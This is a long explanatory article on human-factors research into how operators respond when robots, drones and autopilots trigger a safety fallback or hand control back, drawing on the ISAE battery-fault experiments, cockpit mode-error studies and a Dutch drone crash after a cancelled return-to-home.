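# How human operators respond when a semi-autonomous system turns back or hands back control

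## What are fallback and handback, and what can an operator do about them?

Semi-autonomous systems, such as drones, ground robots, autopilots, automated cars and AI agents, do some of their work alone and some under a person's direction. Many have a *fallback*, a preset, safer behaviour that the system starts by itself when it detects a fault, a limit or a risk. In a *handback*, the system returns control, or a decision, to a person. Either can happen while the person still wants the original task finished. Aviation psychologists and roboticists have studied for decades what people do in that situation.

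*Authority management in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) describes an experiment at ISAE, a French aeronautics and space institute, in which an operator remotely supervised a ground robot on a screen while it searched for targets. When the robot found one, the operator drove it manually to identify the target, watching the panoramic camera picture. At the point where the operator had most to attend to, an unseen experimenter triggered a simulated battery fault, and the robot started driving back to base. Three things changed on the screen. The battery icon went from green to orange, the label for the piloting mode blinked twice and turned from "manual" to "supervised", and the words "Return to base" appeared in green. Most operators kept trying to identify the target, although the robot continued its return whatever they did.

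### Retreat, handback and reduced mode

Here the robot abandons its task and returns to its starting point, a manoeuvre called return to base (or return to home). The robot controls its own movement throughout, so the operator only has to not intervene.

In a handback, the machine stops doing something and a person has to start doing it. The same robot makes one a little earlier in the mission. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) describes how its interface displays a message that it has detected a target and a request for the operator to take manual control, with buttons for yes and no. This is among the most orderly kinds of handback. In the least orderly kind, the autopilot disconnects without the crew realising it, so for a while nobody is flying the aircraft. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods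 and Sarter, 1998) describes a case in between. Ice or engine trouble makes the lift on the two wings unequal, and the autopilot corrects for it without any sign to the crew until it nears the limit of what it can correct. The pilots then take over late and unprepared, and the aircraft lurches. Woods and Sarter call this a "bumpy transfer of control".

Finally, the system can carry on in a reduced mode. In Mercier and colleagues' planning scheme, this is a last resort. If no plan can meet all the goals, the robot adopts a "downgraded plan" that drops one or more of them. For example, a robot might skip its last two search areas to save its battery.

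Missing the change has different consequences in each case. An operator who misses a retreat ends up working against the machine. If the operator misses a handback, there may be no one in control. A reduced mode is probably the easiest to miss because the work visibly continues, and an operator who misses it may believe the whole job is done when part of it is not.

### What the operator can do

Five responses are open to the person at the screen. The table sets them out for the robot with the failing battery.

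| Response | Has the operator noticed? | What the operator does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comply | Usually | Lets go of the steering and lets the robot drive home |
| Persist unaware | No, or has not understood | Goes on steering towards the target |
| Persist deliberately | Yes | Goes on steering towards the target, judging that the battery will last |
| Override | Yes | Cancels the return to base |
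| Weaken the fallback beforehand | Expects it | Lowers, before the mission, the battery level at which the return begins |

Deliberate persistence and override are similar, and one often leads to the other. An override acts against the fallback itself, for example through a cancel command, and can leave an entry in a log, whereas an operator who persists leaves the fallback running and continues the task. Weakening the fallback beforehand is harder to detect than either, because the robot may neither turn back nor show an alert at the critical moment. An investigator who looks only at the minutes before the battery died would miss the earlier change of settings.

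Unaware and deliberate persistence look the same to an observer, because in both the operator's hand is on the joystick and the robot is not getting home. An experiment or accident inquiry should therefore first establish whether the operator noticed the alert. Someone who never saw it needs a better alert, but a louder alarm does not address the reasons, good or bad, of someone who saw it, understood it and disagreed. Aviation psychologists use the term plan continuation for keeping to a plan after conditions have changed enough to call for another, which can happen with or without awareness. The distinction also matters for judging human oversight, since a person who did not know there was anything to overrule has not overruled the machine in any useful sense.

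An operator can act correctly without understanding what the automation is doing. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, put twenty airline pilots through a simulated flight that included an aborted take-off. Of the pilots, 65 per cent did not realise that the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically, was controlling the thrust, so they did not disconnect it. Only four managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of them explained afterwards that he had been trying to follow standard procedure and had not understood what the automation was doing. Other pilots could describe the active settings in the debriefing but had failed to use that knowledge when they needed it. Noticing therefore involves several steps. A person may look at an indicator without taking in what it means, or know what it means in general without connecting it to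 what is happening now. The final action alone does not show which of these occurred, so researchers also use eye-tracking and interviews.

### Why people miss the change

Three ideas from the study of cockpits explain much of what goes wrong at this point.

A *mode* is a state of a device that determines what its controls do. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of someone who presses the power button on a universal remote to start the DVD player but turns off the television, because the remote was in television mode. Woods and Sarter define a mode error as an action that would be right in one mode but is taken when the device is in another. They treat it as a breakdown of the person and machine together, because it requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input depending on its mode.

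A remote control changes mode only when somebody presses a button. Sarter and Woods observed that newer cockpit automation also changes mode by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude or to keep the pilot from putting it into an unsafe configuration. A fallback is a mode change that the machine makes for protection. In the robot experiment, one word replaces another in the piloting mode label, while the battery icon and the "Return to base" message show the reason and the new destination. An operator who misses all three is likely to keep steering as if the robot were still in manual mode.

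An *automation surprise* occurs when the system does something its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. *What the heck is it doing?*, by Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, describes a case on an MD-88 airliner. The pilot set a target altitude, which armed a function that would level the aircraft off there. Close to the target, the autopilot switched by itself into a mode for levelling off smoothly, which disarmed the original function. The pilot then selected a constant rate of climb, which cancelled the levelling mode as well, so the aircraft climbed past the target altitude. The pilot could tell from the aircraft's path that something was wrong, but remarked, "Oops, it didn't arm," when the function had in fact armed and later been disarmed by the autopilot.

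Woods and Sarter found that this is the usual way for crews to discover a surprise: from what the aircraft does, and seldom from the displays. The trouble is that by the time the behaviour looks odd there may be little time left to recover. They give three conditions that make surprises most likely when they come together:

- the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction from its user;
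- the user has gaps in their understanding of how it works in different situations;
- the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and is going to do.

Any fallback meets the first condition because it is designed to act without an instruction. Designers and trainers can still improve the user's understanding and the quality of the feedback, but which of these to work on, and how, is not settled. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, still considered automation surprises a significant safety concern and described two fundamentally different approaches to reducing them. One is based on a norm for how an individual should think, and the other on how people and machines make sense of a situation together. Woods and Sarter lean towards the second approach and reject both "human error" and "over-automation" as diagnoses.

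The third idea, *attentional tunnelling*, explains why operators miss alerts in plain view. *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (Wickens, 2005) defines it as attending to one channel of information, one hypothesis or one goal for longer than is optimal, given the expected consequences of neglecting the others. A robot's operator is supposed to watch the camera picture, so doing this becomes tunnelling only once it has become riskier not to glance at the battery. *A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling* (Begault, Christopher and colleagues, 2016) cites the Eastern Airlines 401 accident of 1972, in which a crew preoccupied with a landing-gear problem ignored auditory warnings about their descent.

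Tessier and Dehais argue that people in this state fail to respond to alarms because they cannot disengage their attention from the task, so adding another signal to the display is of little use. They also describe a vicious circle in which an unexpected change leaves the operator with a wrong picture of the situation, which leads to conflict with the machine. Trying to resolve the conflict absorbs the operator's attention, and the operator then misses the information that would correct the picture.

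### Who may take the steering

Noticing a fallback is one thing and being able to do anything about it is another. The second depends on what Mercier and colleagues call *authority*. They prefer the word to "autonomy", which describes only the machine, whereas authority describes both parties in the same terms and so allows for the possibility that the human is the one making the mistake. Authority in their sense always concerns a particular resource, such as the steering, and a particular pair of parties. It comes in three grades, each stronger than the one before:

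- *access*: a party may use the resource to reach a goal;
- *the right to pre-empt*: a party may take the resource as soon as it needs it, even while the other is using it;
- *the guarantee of keeping control*: once a party has the resource, the other cannot take it away.

If the resource is the robot's steering, and the robot and operator each have only a right of access to it, whoever has the steering keeps it until they release it. Mercier and colleagues call this cooperation. It prevents any struggle for the controls, but it suits the failing battery badly. The robot would have no right to interrupt, so the fallback would give little protection if an operator absorbed in the target didn't notice the problem and held the steering until the battery was flat.

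If the operator has the right to pre-empt and the robot has only access, the operator can move the joystick while the robot is driving to a waypoint and take over the steering at once. The robot cannot take it back, so the operator's control is guaranteed. A designer cannot assign this guarantee separately, because one side of the pair has it exactly when the other lacks the right to pre-empt. Any gain in authority for one is therefore a loss for the other.

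The order can also be reversed in the middle of a mission. In an example from the same paper, the operator breaks the robot's safety distance while steering by hand. A controller that Mercier and colleagues designed on this model would give the robot the right to pre-empt, then withdraw that right from the operator until the robot has restored the distance. Both sides hold the right for a moment between those two steps.

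If that arrangement becomes permanent, Mercier and colleagues call it competition. The operator takes the steering, the robot takes it back, and the operator takes it again. No rule ends the exchange, and neither side is guaranteed to keep control. They call the outcome inefficient or even dangerous. Tessier and Dehais place the robot with the failing battery in this state, with the robot heading for the base while the operator steers it toward the target.

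Giving the human permanent authority to override the automation does not always prevent confusion. On Ressac, a helicopter drone belonging to the French aerospace laboratory Onera, a safety pilot can cut off the automation with a switch at any time and fly by hand for as long as he likes. Pizziol and colleagues describe a trial in July 2011 in which it began to rain while the drone was flying to its first waypoint, and the safety pilot took over to land. On the way he happened to fly over that waypoint. The software, which had no information about the position of the switch, registered the waypoint as reached and moved on to the next phase of its plan. When the rain stopped and the safety pilot gave control back, the drone set off for the second waypoint. The team expected it to head for the first, took its behaviour for a failure and began to panic.

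No one disputed the safety pilot's authority during that flight. Pizziol and colleagues class the episode as a knowledge conflict, in which the parties have compatible goals but conflicting information. They distinguish it from conflicts over contradictory goals or over a resource that both parties need. Unaware persistence is also a knowledge conflict, at least at first, and can end once the operator learns that the battery is failing. In deliberate persistence, the operator already knows about the battery, and the dispute is over whether identifying the target is worth the risk of losing the robot.

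## What do operators do when a robot turns back in the middle of their task?

Most of the operators in the Toulouse experiment kept steering towards the target after the robot had started for home. Their eye movements and their answers afterwards suggest that they had not understood what the robot was doing, which would make this a case of unaware persistence. Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012) give the fullest account in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*. They wanted to test whether a conflict with a machine narrows its operator's attention, and they chose an unmanned vehicle partly because researchers had studied such conflicts much less with these vehicles than in aviation or nuclear power plants.

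### Four minutes with the robot

Thirteen defence staff at ISAE took part, all of whom had operated robots before. Each sat in a closed room in front of a 24-inch screen while a real robot moved around outdoors, out of their sight. They had to find a black metal panel with red stripes, a metre long and 80 centimetres high, and compare the short messages written in white on its front and back. They could read the messages only when the camera was within a metre and a half of the panel, so they had to manoeuvre the robot close to it.

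The mission lasted about four minutes. The robot drove to the search area by itself and scanned for the panel, and then an on-screen message told the operator to take over. Once the operator was steering near the panel, a hidden experimenter triggered the low-battery event by hand. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), who used the same set-up in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, explain that a fixed timer would have caught operators at different points in the task because the robot's speed could vary.

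The participants knew that this might happen. They had trained for 20 minutes to drive the robot using the camera picture, and the experimenters had taught them about four possible faults: a low battery, a communication breakdown, a lost GPS signal and a failed ultrasound sensor. They had learned how each fault would look on the screen and what the robot would do. If the battery was low, they were told to let the robot return to base immediately. Everyone practised detecting and handling each fault once, and the experimenters checked that they understood the procedures. Operators who kept steering were therefore breaking an explicit rule that they had rehearsed shortly before.

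The event set off the three alerts already described, with a "Low battery" message below the battery icon. All three were visual.

While the robot was driving itself, any movement of the joystick gave the operator control until he or she released it. After the battery alert, the robot drove away as soon as the operator let go, and most operators responded by taking over repeatedly. This probably made the problem harder to diagnose, because each correction worked while the operator held the stick. The controls therefore seemed to be working, and the only odd thing was that the robot drove off between corrections. Since the robot always resumed its return, the cycle could end only if the operator abandoned the task.

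### What the thirteen did

Nine of the thirteen kept trying to identify the target. They had 50 seconds to detect the failure. In the debriefing, all nine said that the robot's behaviour had surprised them, but that they had not noticed the low battery or the other changes on the screen. The other four said they had noticed the failure quickly and decided to let the robot go.

Eye-tracking data support what the participants said about the battery in the debriefing. None of the nine looked at the battery display during the conflict, while each of the other four looked at it at least once. The debriefing alone would be weak evidence, because someone who has just broken an instruction has an obvious reason to say that he did not see the alert.

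In the 2011 experiment, a changed display put the explanation where operators were already looking, and ten out of eleven let the robot turn back. The explanation should have made less difference if operators with the ordinary display had been determined to finish the task whatever the battery level. This result does not explain why a few informed operators carry on anyway.

Dehais and colleagues also measured heart rate and gaze, with these results for the period after the battery alert:

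| Measure | Nine who persisted | Four who let the robot go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heart rate above resting level | 16.77 beats per minute | 3.21 beats per minute |
| Share of gaze time on the video | 95.43% | 82.10% |
| Areas of the display looked at | 3.11 | 7.75 |

The researchers compared the two groups only descriptively, because one group had just four people, too few for a statistical test. Within the group of nine, they tested for differences between successive stages of the mission. The operators had higher heart rates, spent more time looking at the video and looked at fewer parts of the screen during the battery failure than while they were identifying the target.

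Dehais and colleagues take the difference in heart rate as a sign that the persisters were under more stress and putting more mental effort into the conflict. That may be right, but the difference could also have arisen because the other four had stopped driving. A person who has put down the joystick has less reason to stare at the camera picture and can be expected to calm down, so the contrast in the table could be a result of the decision to let go and may not be evidence of what caused it.

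The differences from before the battery alert are more interesting because nobody had given up the task yet. In every earlier stage, the four who later understood spent less of their time on the video and looked at more of the screen than the others. Their heart rates were also lower during the search and the identification. Dehais and colleagues connect this with an earlier aviation study by Thomas and Wickens, in which participants who scanned more displays, more often, were better at detecting unexpected events. If the pattern holds up, researchers might be able to tell before a fallback begins which operators are likely to miss it, but the finding is tentative because one of the groups had only four people.

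### Looking at an alert and understanding it

"They didn't see the alerts" is not quite an adequate summary. Mercier and colleagues published a table of fourteen participants in the same experiment that lists, for each person, which alerts they looked at and whether they understood the reason for the conflict. Ten of the fourteen did not. Grouping the participants by what they looked at gives the following:

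| Alerts looked at | People | How many understood | Duration of conflict for those who understood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 0 | |
| "Supervised" only | 3 | 0 | |
| "Return to base" only | 1 | 0 | |
| Battery only | 1 | 0 | |
| "Supervised" and "Return to base" | 2 | 0 | |
| Battery and "Supervised" | 2 | 2 | 10 and 35 seconds |
| Battery and "Return to base" | 1 | 1 | 18 seconds |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 6 seconds |

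Eleven people looked at one or more of the three alerts, but only four of them understood. All four had looked at the battery alert and at one or both of the others. No one understood from one alert alone, so the three alerts did not serve as separate chances to get the message across.

I think the most natural explanation is that the alerts carried different parts of the message. "Supervised" and "Return to base" describe what the robot is doing, and the battery icon gives the reason. Two people looked at both of the first two alerts and still had not understood after 50 seconds. One person looked only at the battery icon, which wasn't enough either.

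It is still odd that the label "Return to base" did not alert these operators that the robot was turning back. One possible reason is that the display always showed the current stage of the mission in green, so the label's colour did not suggest an emergency. Another is that operators who were concentrating on lining up the camera looked at the label without noticing that it had changed. This second explanation would also reconcile the table with the 2012 debriefings, in which the persisters said they had noticed nothing at all.

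Looking at the battery display was strongly associated with understanding what was going on, even in such a small group. Four of the five people who looked at it understood, and none of the other nine did. If looking at the battery had nothing to do with understanding, all four would fall among those five by chance only about once in 200 times. However, the table doesn't give the order of events. An operator might look at the battery, connect it with the robot's behaviour and so work out what is going on. Or he might guess from "Return to base" that the battery is low and then look at the icon to check. In the second case, he would look at the battery because he already understood, and the table would make combining the alerts look more necessary than it is.

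A glance at an alert is poor evidence that an operator is informed. Seven of the ten people who never understood had looked at the alert, so a system that used gaze to confirm receipt would have counted it as received.

### One group of operators or three?

The Toulouse team reported that ten of fourteen participants persisted with their task in 2010, eight of twelve in 2011 and nine of thirteen in 2012. In each report, exactly four people understood and let the robot go. That would be an unlikely coincidence for three separate groups, so the reports may share participants rather than being independent replications.

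The published averages are roughly consistent with the thirteen people of 2012 being the twelve of 2011, who were the control group with the ordinary display, plus one more. The thirteen had a mean age of 27.84, so their ages add up to about 362 years. The twelve had a mean age of 28.25, which makes 339. The extra person would have been 23, which also fits the reported spread of ages. The number of screen areas that people looked at during the failure totals 59 for the thirteen and 56 for the twelve, so the extra person would have looked at three, almost exactly the average for a persister. The same subtraction gives that person a heart rate 26 beats above the resting level and 94 per cent of the time spent watching the video, both plausible for a persister.

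The education figures are inconsistent. The missing person would have had about 14 years of education, well below the average of 17, so removing them should have lowered the standard deviation, but the reported value rises from 1.86 to 2.27 years. Either one of the papers contains a mistake or the groups differ in some way that the other averages don't show.

The fourteen participants of 2010 also match the thirteen of 2012 if we leave out the one persister who looked at the battery. The remaining thirteen are nine persisters who never looked at it and four others who all did, exactly as in the later paper. The groups that saw a changed display match as well. Ten of twelve let the robot go at once in 2010, and ten of eleven did in 2011, after Dehais and colleagues had dropped a twelfth participant because of a technical problem with the eye-tracking.

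It seems much more likely than not that the three reports describe largely the same people, though the evidence is not proof and the researchers do not mention an overlap. The reports should therefore count as one result from about fourteen operators, rather than being added together to say that 27 out of 39 persisted. The table of fourteen appears both in *Authority sharing in human-robot systems*, which Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010) presented at a workshop in Toulouse, and in their French article *Détection et résolution de conflits d'autorité dans un système homme-robot*.

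If the overlap is real, the clean 2012 split, in which no persister looked at the battery and everyone else did, depends on leaving out one person. That person could have been left out for a good reason, such as a faulty recording. The main finding stands either way, because that person also did not understand the situation.

### Did the conflict cause the tunnelling?

Dehais and colleagues conclude that the conflict could narrow people's attention and that it led to *perseveration*, meaning that people carried on with an activity after it had stopped being relevant. The experiment provides much stronger evidence that people persisted than it does for the cause.

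The experiment had no condition in which the battery ran low and the operator didn't mind. For example, the alert could have come while the robot was driving itself and the operator had nothing urgent to do, or just after the operator had finished reading both messages. If people also missed the alert then, the conflict of goals would have little to do with why they missed it. The other three faults could not provide this comparison, because they were included to complicate the scenario and keep participants from expecting the battery failure, and each participant met only one conflict.

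Attention seems to have been narrowing before any conflict existed. Among the nine persisters, the share of time spent on the video rose at every stage of the mission, including before the battery alert. The number of areas they looked at was already falling when they moved from searching to identifying. So a busy operator may simply have been watching the video, as the task required, and missed what changed elsewhere. The missed alerts would then produce the conflict, whereas Dehais and colleagues favour an explanation in which the conflict causes stress and narrows attention further.

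The argument for stress as the reason is that the visual demands of the task did not increase when the battery failed, yet the persisters' heart rates went up and their gaze narrowed. I find this only partly convincing. Reading a message from a robot that rolls away whenever you let go of the stick is harder than reading it from one that stays put, even if the picture on the screen is no more complicated. The operators were also further into the task by then, and there was no comparison group that went on identifying the target for another 50 seconds without a battery failure.

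The two accounts have different practical consequences. If being busy is enough, operators will miss any fallback that begins at a demanding moment, including one they would have welcomed. If the conflict itself is the cause, the problem should be worst when a fallback interrupts something the operator badly wants to finish. Tessier and Dehais cite a report by the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, that attributes more than 40 per cent of casualties in light-aircraft crashes to attentional tunnelling. That suggests tunnelling is a serious problem, but accident statistics like this don't settle which account is right, because they don't show what started the tunnelling in each case.

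Dehais and colleagues offer two further explanations for the persistence. One is commitment. People find a goal harder to drop the longer and more strongly they have pursued it, and identifying the target was the purpose of the mission. The other is the "first failure" effect, in which operators with competing goals often fail to notice the first time that automation goes wrong. The robot had not gone wrong here, but it may well have looked that way to the operator. If the first-failure effect explains the persistence, an operator who has been through one conflict should do much better the next time, whereas commitment to the target could be just as strong on the tenth mission as on the first. An experiment with one conflict per person cannot separate the two explanations.

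The experiment also does not give a reliable estimate of how common the behaviour is. Nine of the thirteen operators persisted, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 39 to 91 per cent. Dehais and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that chance may have played a part. They explain that an outdoor robot needs a team of technicians and engineers to prepare it, and that specialised participants have little time. They planned to repeat the experiment indoors with smaller robots, more people and a wider range of conflicts. Repeating it with audible alerts would also be useful. According to the 2011 paper, the team used visual alerts because it was studying visual attention, so the results do not show how many of these operators would have missed a buzzer.

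Even attentive operators can misunderstand a robot if the interface doesn't give them the information they need. When the Ressac drone surprised its team after the rain, three pilots were on duty and about a dozen other people were checking the mission plan or doing other jobs. According to Pizziol and colleagues, none of them correctly interpreted what the drone was doing. It is unlikely that so many people were all focused on the same thing. More likely, the ground station had not registered the drone's change of phase, so the information they needed never reached them. In the Toulouse experiment, the explanation was on the screen for anyone who looked in the right places, but the two situations probably felt much the same to the people involved.

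### When a drone has already chosen where to crash

A later experiment by researchers at Onera and ISAE studied a machine whose choice the operator might object to on moral grounds. Collart, Gateau and colleagues (2015), in *Human-Robot Systems Facing Ethical Conflicts*, asked 22 people to supervise ten simulated drones that were surveying a city. The participants also had to manage flight parameters continuously, and to memorise and apply instructions. Then one of the drones was damaged and had to crash somewhere. It had a default choice of crash site, which was meant to look like the drone's own moral decision. The operator could confirm this choice, change it or leave it to the drone. One group faced a crash with a moral dilemma first, while the other began with a crash that raised no moral question.

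Of the 22 participants, one let the drone decide and 21 stepped in to confirm or change its choice. But according to the eye-tracker, 19 of the 22 had not seen what the drone had chosen, so at least 18 of those who stepped in did not know what they were confirming or overruling. Their interventions are therefore weak evidence that they took their responsibility seriously or distrusted a machine that makes moral decisions. Collart and colleagues had predicted that operators would distrust the default, and they rightly left that prediction undecided.

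This failure differs from the one with the ground robot, where operators worked against a decision they did not know the robot had made. The drone's operators were entitled to make the decision themselves, and did, but they did not use the drone's choice as information. A log of the experiment would be misleading as evidence of oversight, because it would show a human approving or correcting the machine in almost every case.

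The other results are less clear. People took an average of 14.1 seconds to decide in the moral case and 11.9 seconds in the other, but the difference was not statistically significant. Response times depended on which case came first, and Collart and colleagues wondered whether people were reacting to surprise as well as to the moral decision. Forehead sensors detected increased oxygenation in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in moral dilemmas, but surprise, hand movements or the sensitivity of the equipment could also explain the increase. But participants' answers to a questionnaire afterwards were consistent with what they had done.

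The number 19 also needs some caution, because Collart and colleagues list the bad design of the crash-decision window among their study's limitations. If the default was hard to find in that window, the result may reflect the window's design more than how operators treat a machine's decisions. The researchers planned a new version with 40 repetitions of each kind of crash, partly to remove the effect of surprise. That makes sense for measuring moral reasoning, but surprise is an important part of the problem for someone interested in fallbacks, since an operator who has dealt with 39 crashes is no longer in the position of a person whose robot turns round for the first time.

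*Fire! Do Not Fire!* uses a battlefield simulation to study how a system's autonomy affects moral decisions and people's sense of agency. Participants decide whether to start an attack when moral values conflict. The researchers conclude that the simulation is suitable for future work on these effects, but this does not yet show how operators respond when a robot turns back in the middle of a task.

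## Why do some operators cancel a fallback they have understood?

On 30 June 2023, a drone pilot in the Netherlands received a message that his drone had begun to fly home because its battery was running low. He cancelled the return and carried on, and the drone never came back. Unlike most operators in the Toulouse robot experiment, he knew what the machine was doing, and that it might not be able to get home later.

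The fullest account is in the Dutch Safety Board's *Quarterly Aviation Report Q3 2023* (2023). The drone, a small DJI Mavic 2 Enterprise quadcopter, was on a flight to detect offences. The Board left out the location and registration because of the nature of the flight, but the Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, lists the police as the operator.

### How the pilot's options shrank

The first warning came when the battery fell below 30 per cent, a level the pilot had chosen himself. He deliberately ignored it and kept the drone hovering because of what the Board calls "operational needs and pressure to accomplish the mission". Moments later, he cancelled the automatic return.

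| What the drone did | What the pilot did | What he could still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warned that the battery was below 30% | Ignored the warning and kept hovering | Fly home, or land somewhere else |
| Started its automatic return | Cancelled the return | Land somewhere else, and perhaps still get home |
| Began to land by itself, with the battery critically low | Steered towards an alternative landing site | Move the drone sideways on its way down |
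| Went on landing, with road traffic near the site | Steered over several trees towards an open field | Nothing, once the connection failed |

DJI's software uses the drone's height and distance from home to calculate when to start the return. If the pilot does nothing for ten seconds, the drone flies back. According to DJI's *Mavic 2 Enterprise User Manual* (2018), the pilot can cancel a return by pressing the return button again, so an override takes very little effort. The automatic landing starts when the battery has only enough charge left to bring the drone down from its current height, and the pilot cannot cancel it.

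The charge available between the return and the landing is therefore roughly what the drone would have used to fly home, plus any reserve. If hovering drains the battery about as fast as flying does, a pilot who cancels the return two minutes from home gains about two minutes of hovering. That may be why the critical warning came sooner than this pilot expected, although the Board gives no times or distances to confirm it.

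He had understood the fallback he cancelled better than the one that followed it. He had accepted that he might have to land away from home, but he seems not to have allowed for the drone choosing when. A pilot who lands early by choice can wait for the traffic to clear or look for another field, whereas he had to find a new site during the descent.

On 29 August, the same operator had a similar occurrence with a similar drone. The Board thought the two so alike that it did not investigate the second further. With two such events in two months, it is harder to blame the first on one reckless pilot, and more likely that the conditions under which the operator's pilots were flying contributed.

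The operator's later advice to others hints at what those conditions were. The operator warns about the pressure to keep flying when, for example, no full batteries are left. Obeying the return delays the mission by a few minutes if a full battery is ready, but may end it if there isn't one. The operator also says that pilots who consciously decide to continue should prepare for a forced landing and think about an alternative site, so it evidently expects some pilots to keep doing this.

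### Plan continuation in the cockpit

Aviation psychologists saw the same behaviour in airline crews long before small drones were common. Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, examined cases from a set of 37 airline accidents in which American investigators had found that the crew's behaviour was a cause. Tactical decision errors contributed to 25 of them. Crews commonly kept to the original plan although conditions suggested another course, for instance by continuing a landing when it might have been wiser to climb away and try again. According to *Continuation Bias*, an article from the aviation safety site SKYbrary, such decisions made up almost 75 per cent of the tactical errors in those accidents.

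According to Orasanu and Martin, a crew can err by misreading the situation and so solving the wrong problem, or by reading it correctly and choosing a bad course of action. Unaware persistence comes from misreading the situation. An operator who cancels a return they have understood is choosing a course of action, and the choice is unusually clear-cut because DJI advises pilots to go home or land immediately when the message appears. Orasanu and Martin would call this a rule-based decision, in which the situation has one prescribed response.

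Other writers use the term more narrowly. SKYbrary's *Plan Continuation Bias* (2026) defines it as an "unconscious cognitive bias", which hardly describes a pilot who ignored one warning, cancelled a return and had another landing site in mind. *The perseveration syndrome in the pilot's activity* (Dehais, Tessier and colleagues, 2009) attributes perseveration to an impaired ability to shift attention. That could explain why a pilot fails to reconsider, but it explains less well why he would press a cancel button, since he must have attended to the return to stop it. Attention may still have played a part if the investigation below the aircraft occupied him so much that he did not think through what would happen next.

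### Pilots who had been told not to land

Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron had already tried to interrupt this behaviour in a flight simulator. *GHOST* (2003) describes 21 test flights by pilots with between five and 3,500 hours of experience. Nineteen of the flights went from Toulouse-Blagnac airport via three waypoints to nearby Francazal, where the weather made landing dangerous. In one version, the runway came into view only when it was too late to land. In the other, it was visible from far away but vanished into thick fog as the pilot approached. The safe decision was to fly back to Blagnac.

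Seven pilots flew without any special help, and none of them turned back. Four crashed, and three landed only because the runway happened to appear in a gap between fog banks. Afterwards, all seven admitted that their decision had been wrong and dangerous, but they knew the outcome by then, so this does not show that they had seen the danger at the time.

For the other twelve pilots, an experimenter blanked out the instrument they were using to find Francazal. Two short messages appeared in its place, warning that landing was dangerous and directing the pilot to the central display, which showed that visibility was low and gave an instruction to return to Blagnac. Nine of the twelve turned back. If the messages had made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 420 chance that all nine of the pilots who turned back were in this group.

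Of the three who went on, one had already flown five circuits around Francazal, said he was obsessed with landing, and had not noticed the messages. His was a case of unaware persistence, and he crashed. The other two said they knew they were flying badly and had done so on purpose to test the simulator. One of them crashed, and the other avoided a crash by luck.

The figure of two deliberate persisters out of twelve is not very useful because they had nothing to lose. A pilot in a simulator can reasonably ignore a warning to see what the simulator does, but would not have that reason in a real aircraft. Any simulator study of deliberate persistence has this problem, because researchers cannot reproduce the real consequences of flying into fog.

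Drone pilots can lose expensive equipment or injure someone else, but they are not on board if the aircraft crashes. Australian investigators of the Docklands accident, described below, thought the low risk to the crew might have changed how the crew saw or tolerated the danger.

The nine pilots who turned back provide better evidence about causes. They said the intervention was directly responsible for their change of mind. A reminder about the fog should not have changed many minds if most pilots had already weighed the danger and decided that landing at Francazal was worth it. The wording also mattered. Pilots took the message "Don't land" for a bug in the simulator and ignored it, but they acted at once when instructed to fly back to Blagnac. They may have lacked another plan, or they may simply have done as they were told. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

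### Which causes have support?

Researchers and investigators have proposed at least six reasons for carrying on: the value of the goal, how near it is, the time already spent, social pressure, a belief that the safety margin is generous, and past success. These reasons often occur together. For example, a pilot circling just above Francazal has reached his destination and has spent a whole flight getting there. All seven unaided pilots persisted, but it is hard to tell from this which reason moved them.

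**Past success** is the explanation with the most direct support in Orasanu and Martin's review. They cite Hollenbeck and colleagues, who found that past success influences how much risk people take in decisions made in stages, and Schuch, who concluded from an analysis of mid-air collisions that experienced pilots become desensitised after many uneventful flights and stop scanning the sky. A course of action that has worked before usually works again, so these pilots' inference is reasonable, but past success is weak evidence against rare failures. Thirty flights without an accident are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an accident rate of almost one in ten, and they provide even less evidence about conditions that none of the flights included.

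A **belief in a generous margin** can come from past success or from knowing how the equipment works. A pilot may have good reason to think that the maker set a limit for a heavier load or worse weather. Orasanu and Martin suggest that underestimating risk may have contributed to the accidents, along with ambiguous signs, conflicting goals and a failure to think through the consequences. The accident at Henley, discussed below, appears to have involved a belief in a generous margin, but one pilot's explanation afterwards is much weaker evidence than an experiment.

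How much the **value of the goal** sways an operator may depend on whether they see turning back as a loss. Kahneman and Tversky found that people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. For example, someone might keep a sure gain of £50 rather than gamble it, but accept an even chance of losing £100 to avoid a sure loss of £50. A return to base can look like a sure loss of the mission, while carrying on offers a chance of losing nothing. Experiments support the general effect, but Orasanu and Martin only raised the question of whether pilots see a diversion this way.

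**Time already spent** and **nearness to completion** are harder to tell apart, because both usually increase as a task goes on. They are very different reasons to continue, though, since an operator who needs ten more seconds to finish has little left to risk, while an hour already spent is gone whatever he does next. In *GHOST*, eight of the nine pilots who had flown two circuits before the intervention turned back, compared with one of the three who had flown more. This hints that time spent matters, but the researchers did not set out to vary the number of circuits, and one of the two pilots who continued after more than two circuits was the man who said he was testing the simulator. A proper test would interrupt some people early in a short task and others at the same distance from the end of a long one.

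The remaining explanation is **social pressure**, which appears in all the drone accidents in this section. Orasanu and Martin include pressure from peers and from the organisation among the conflicting goals that can outweigh safety. The accidents make this explanation plausible, but they don't show how much the pressure affected pilots' decisions. A pilot who has lost an aircraft has an obvious reason to mention pressure, and investigators seldom interview pilots who abandoned a flight despite the same pressure. People can also persist with no client or chief executive waiting, as the one participant who knowingly carried on in the 2011 robot experiment did.

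### Two accidents without a cancelled return

In two other drone accidents, the pilots described pressure much like the Dutch pilot's, but neither cancelled an automatic return. They made their riskiest decisions before take-off.

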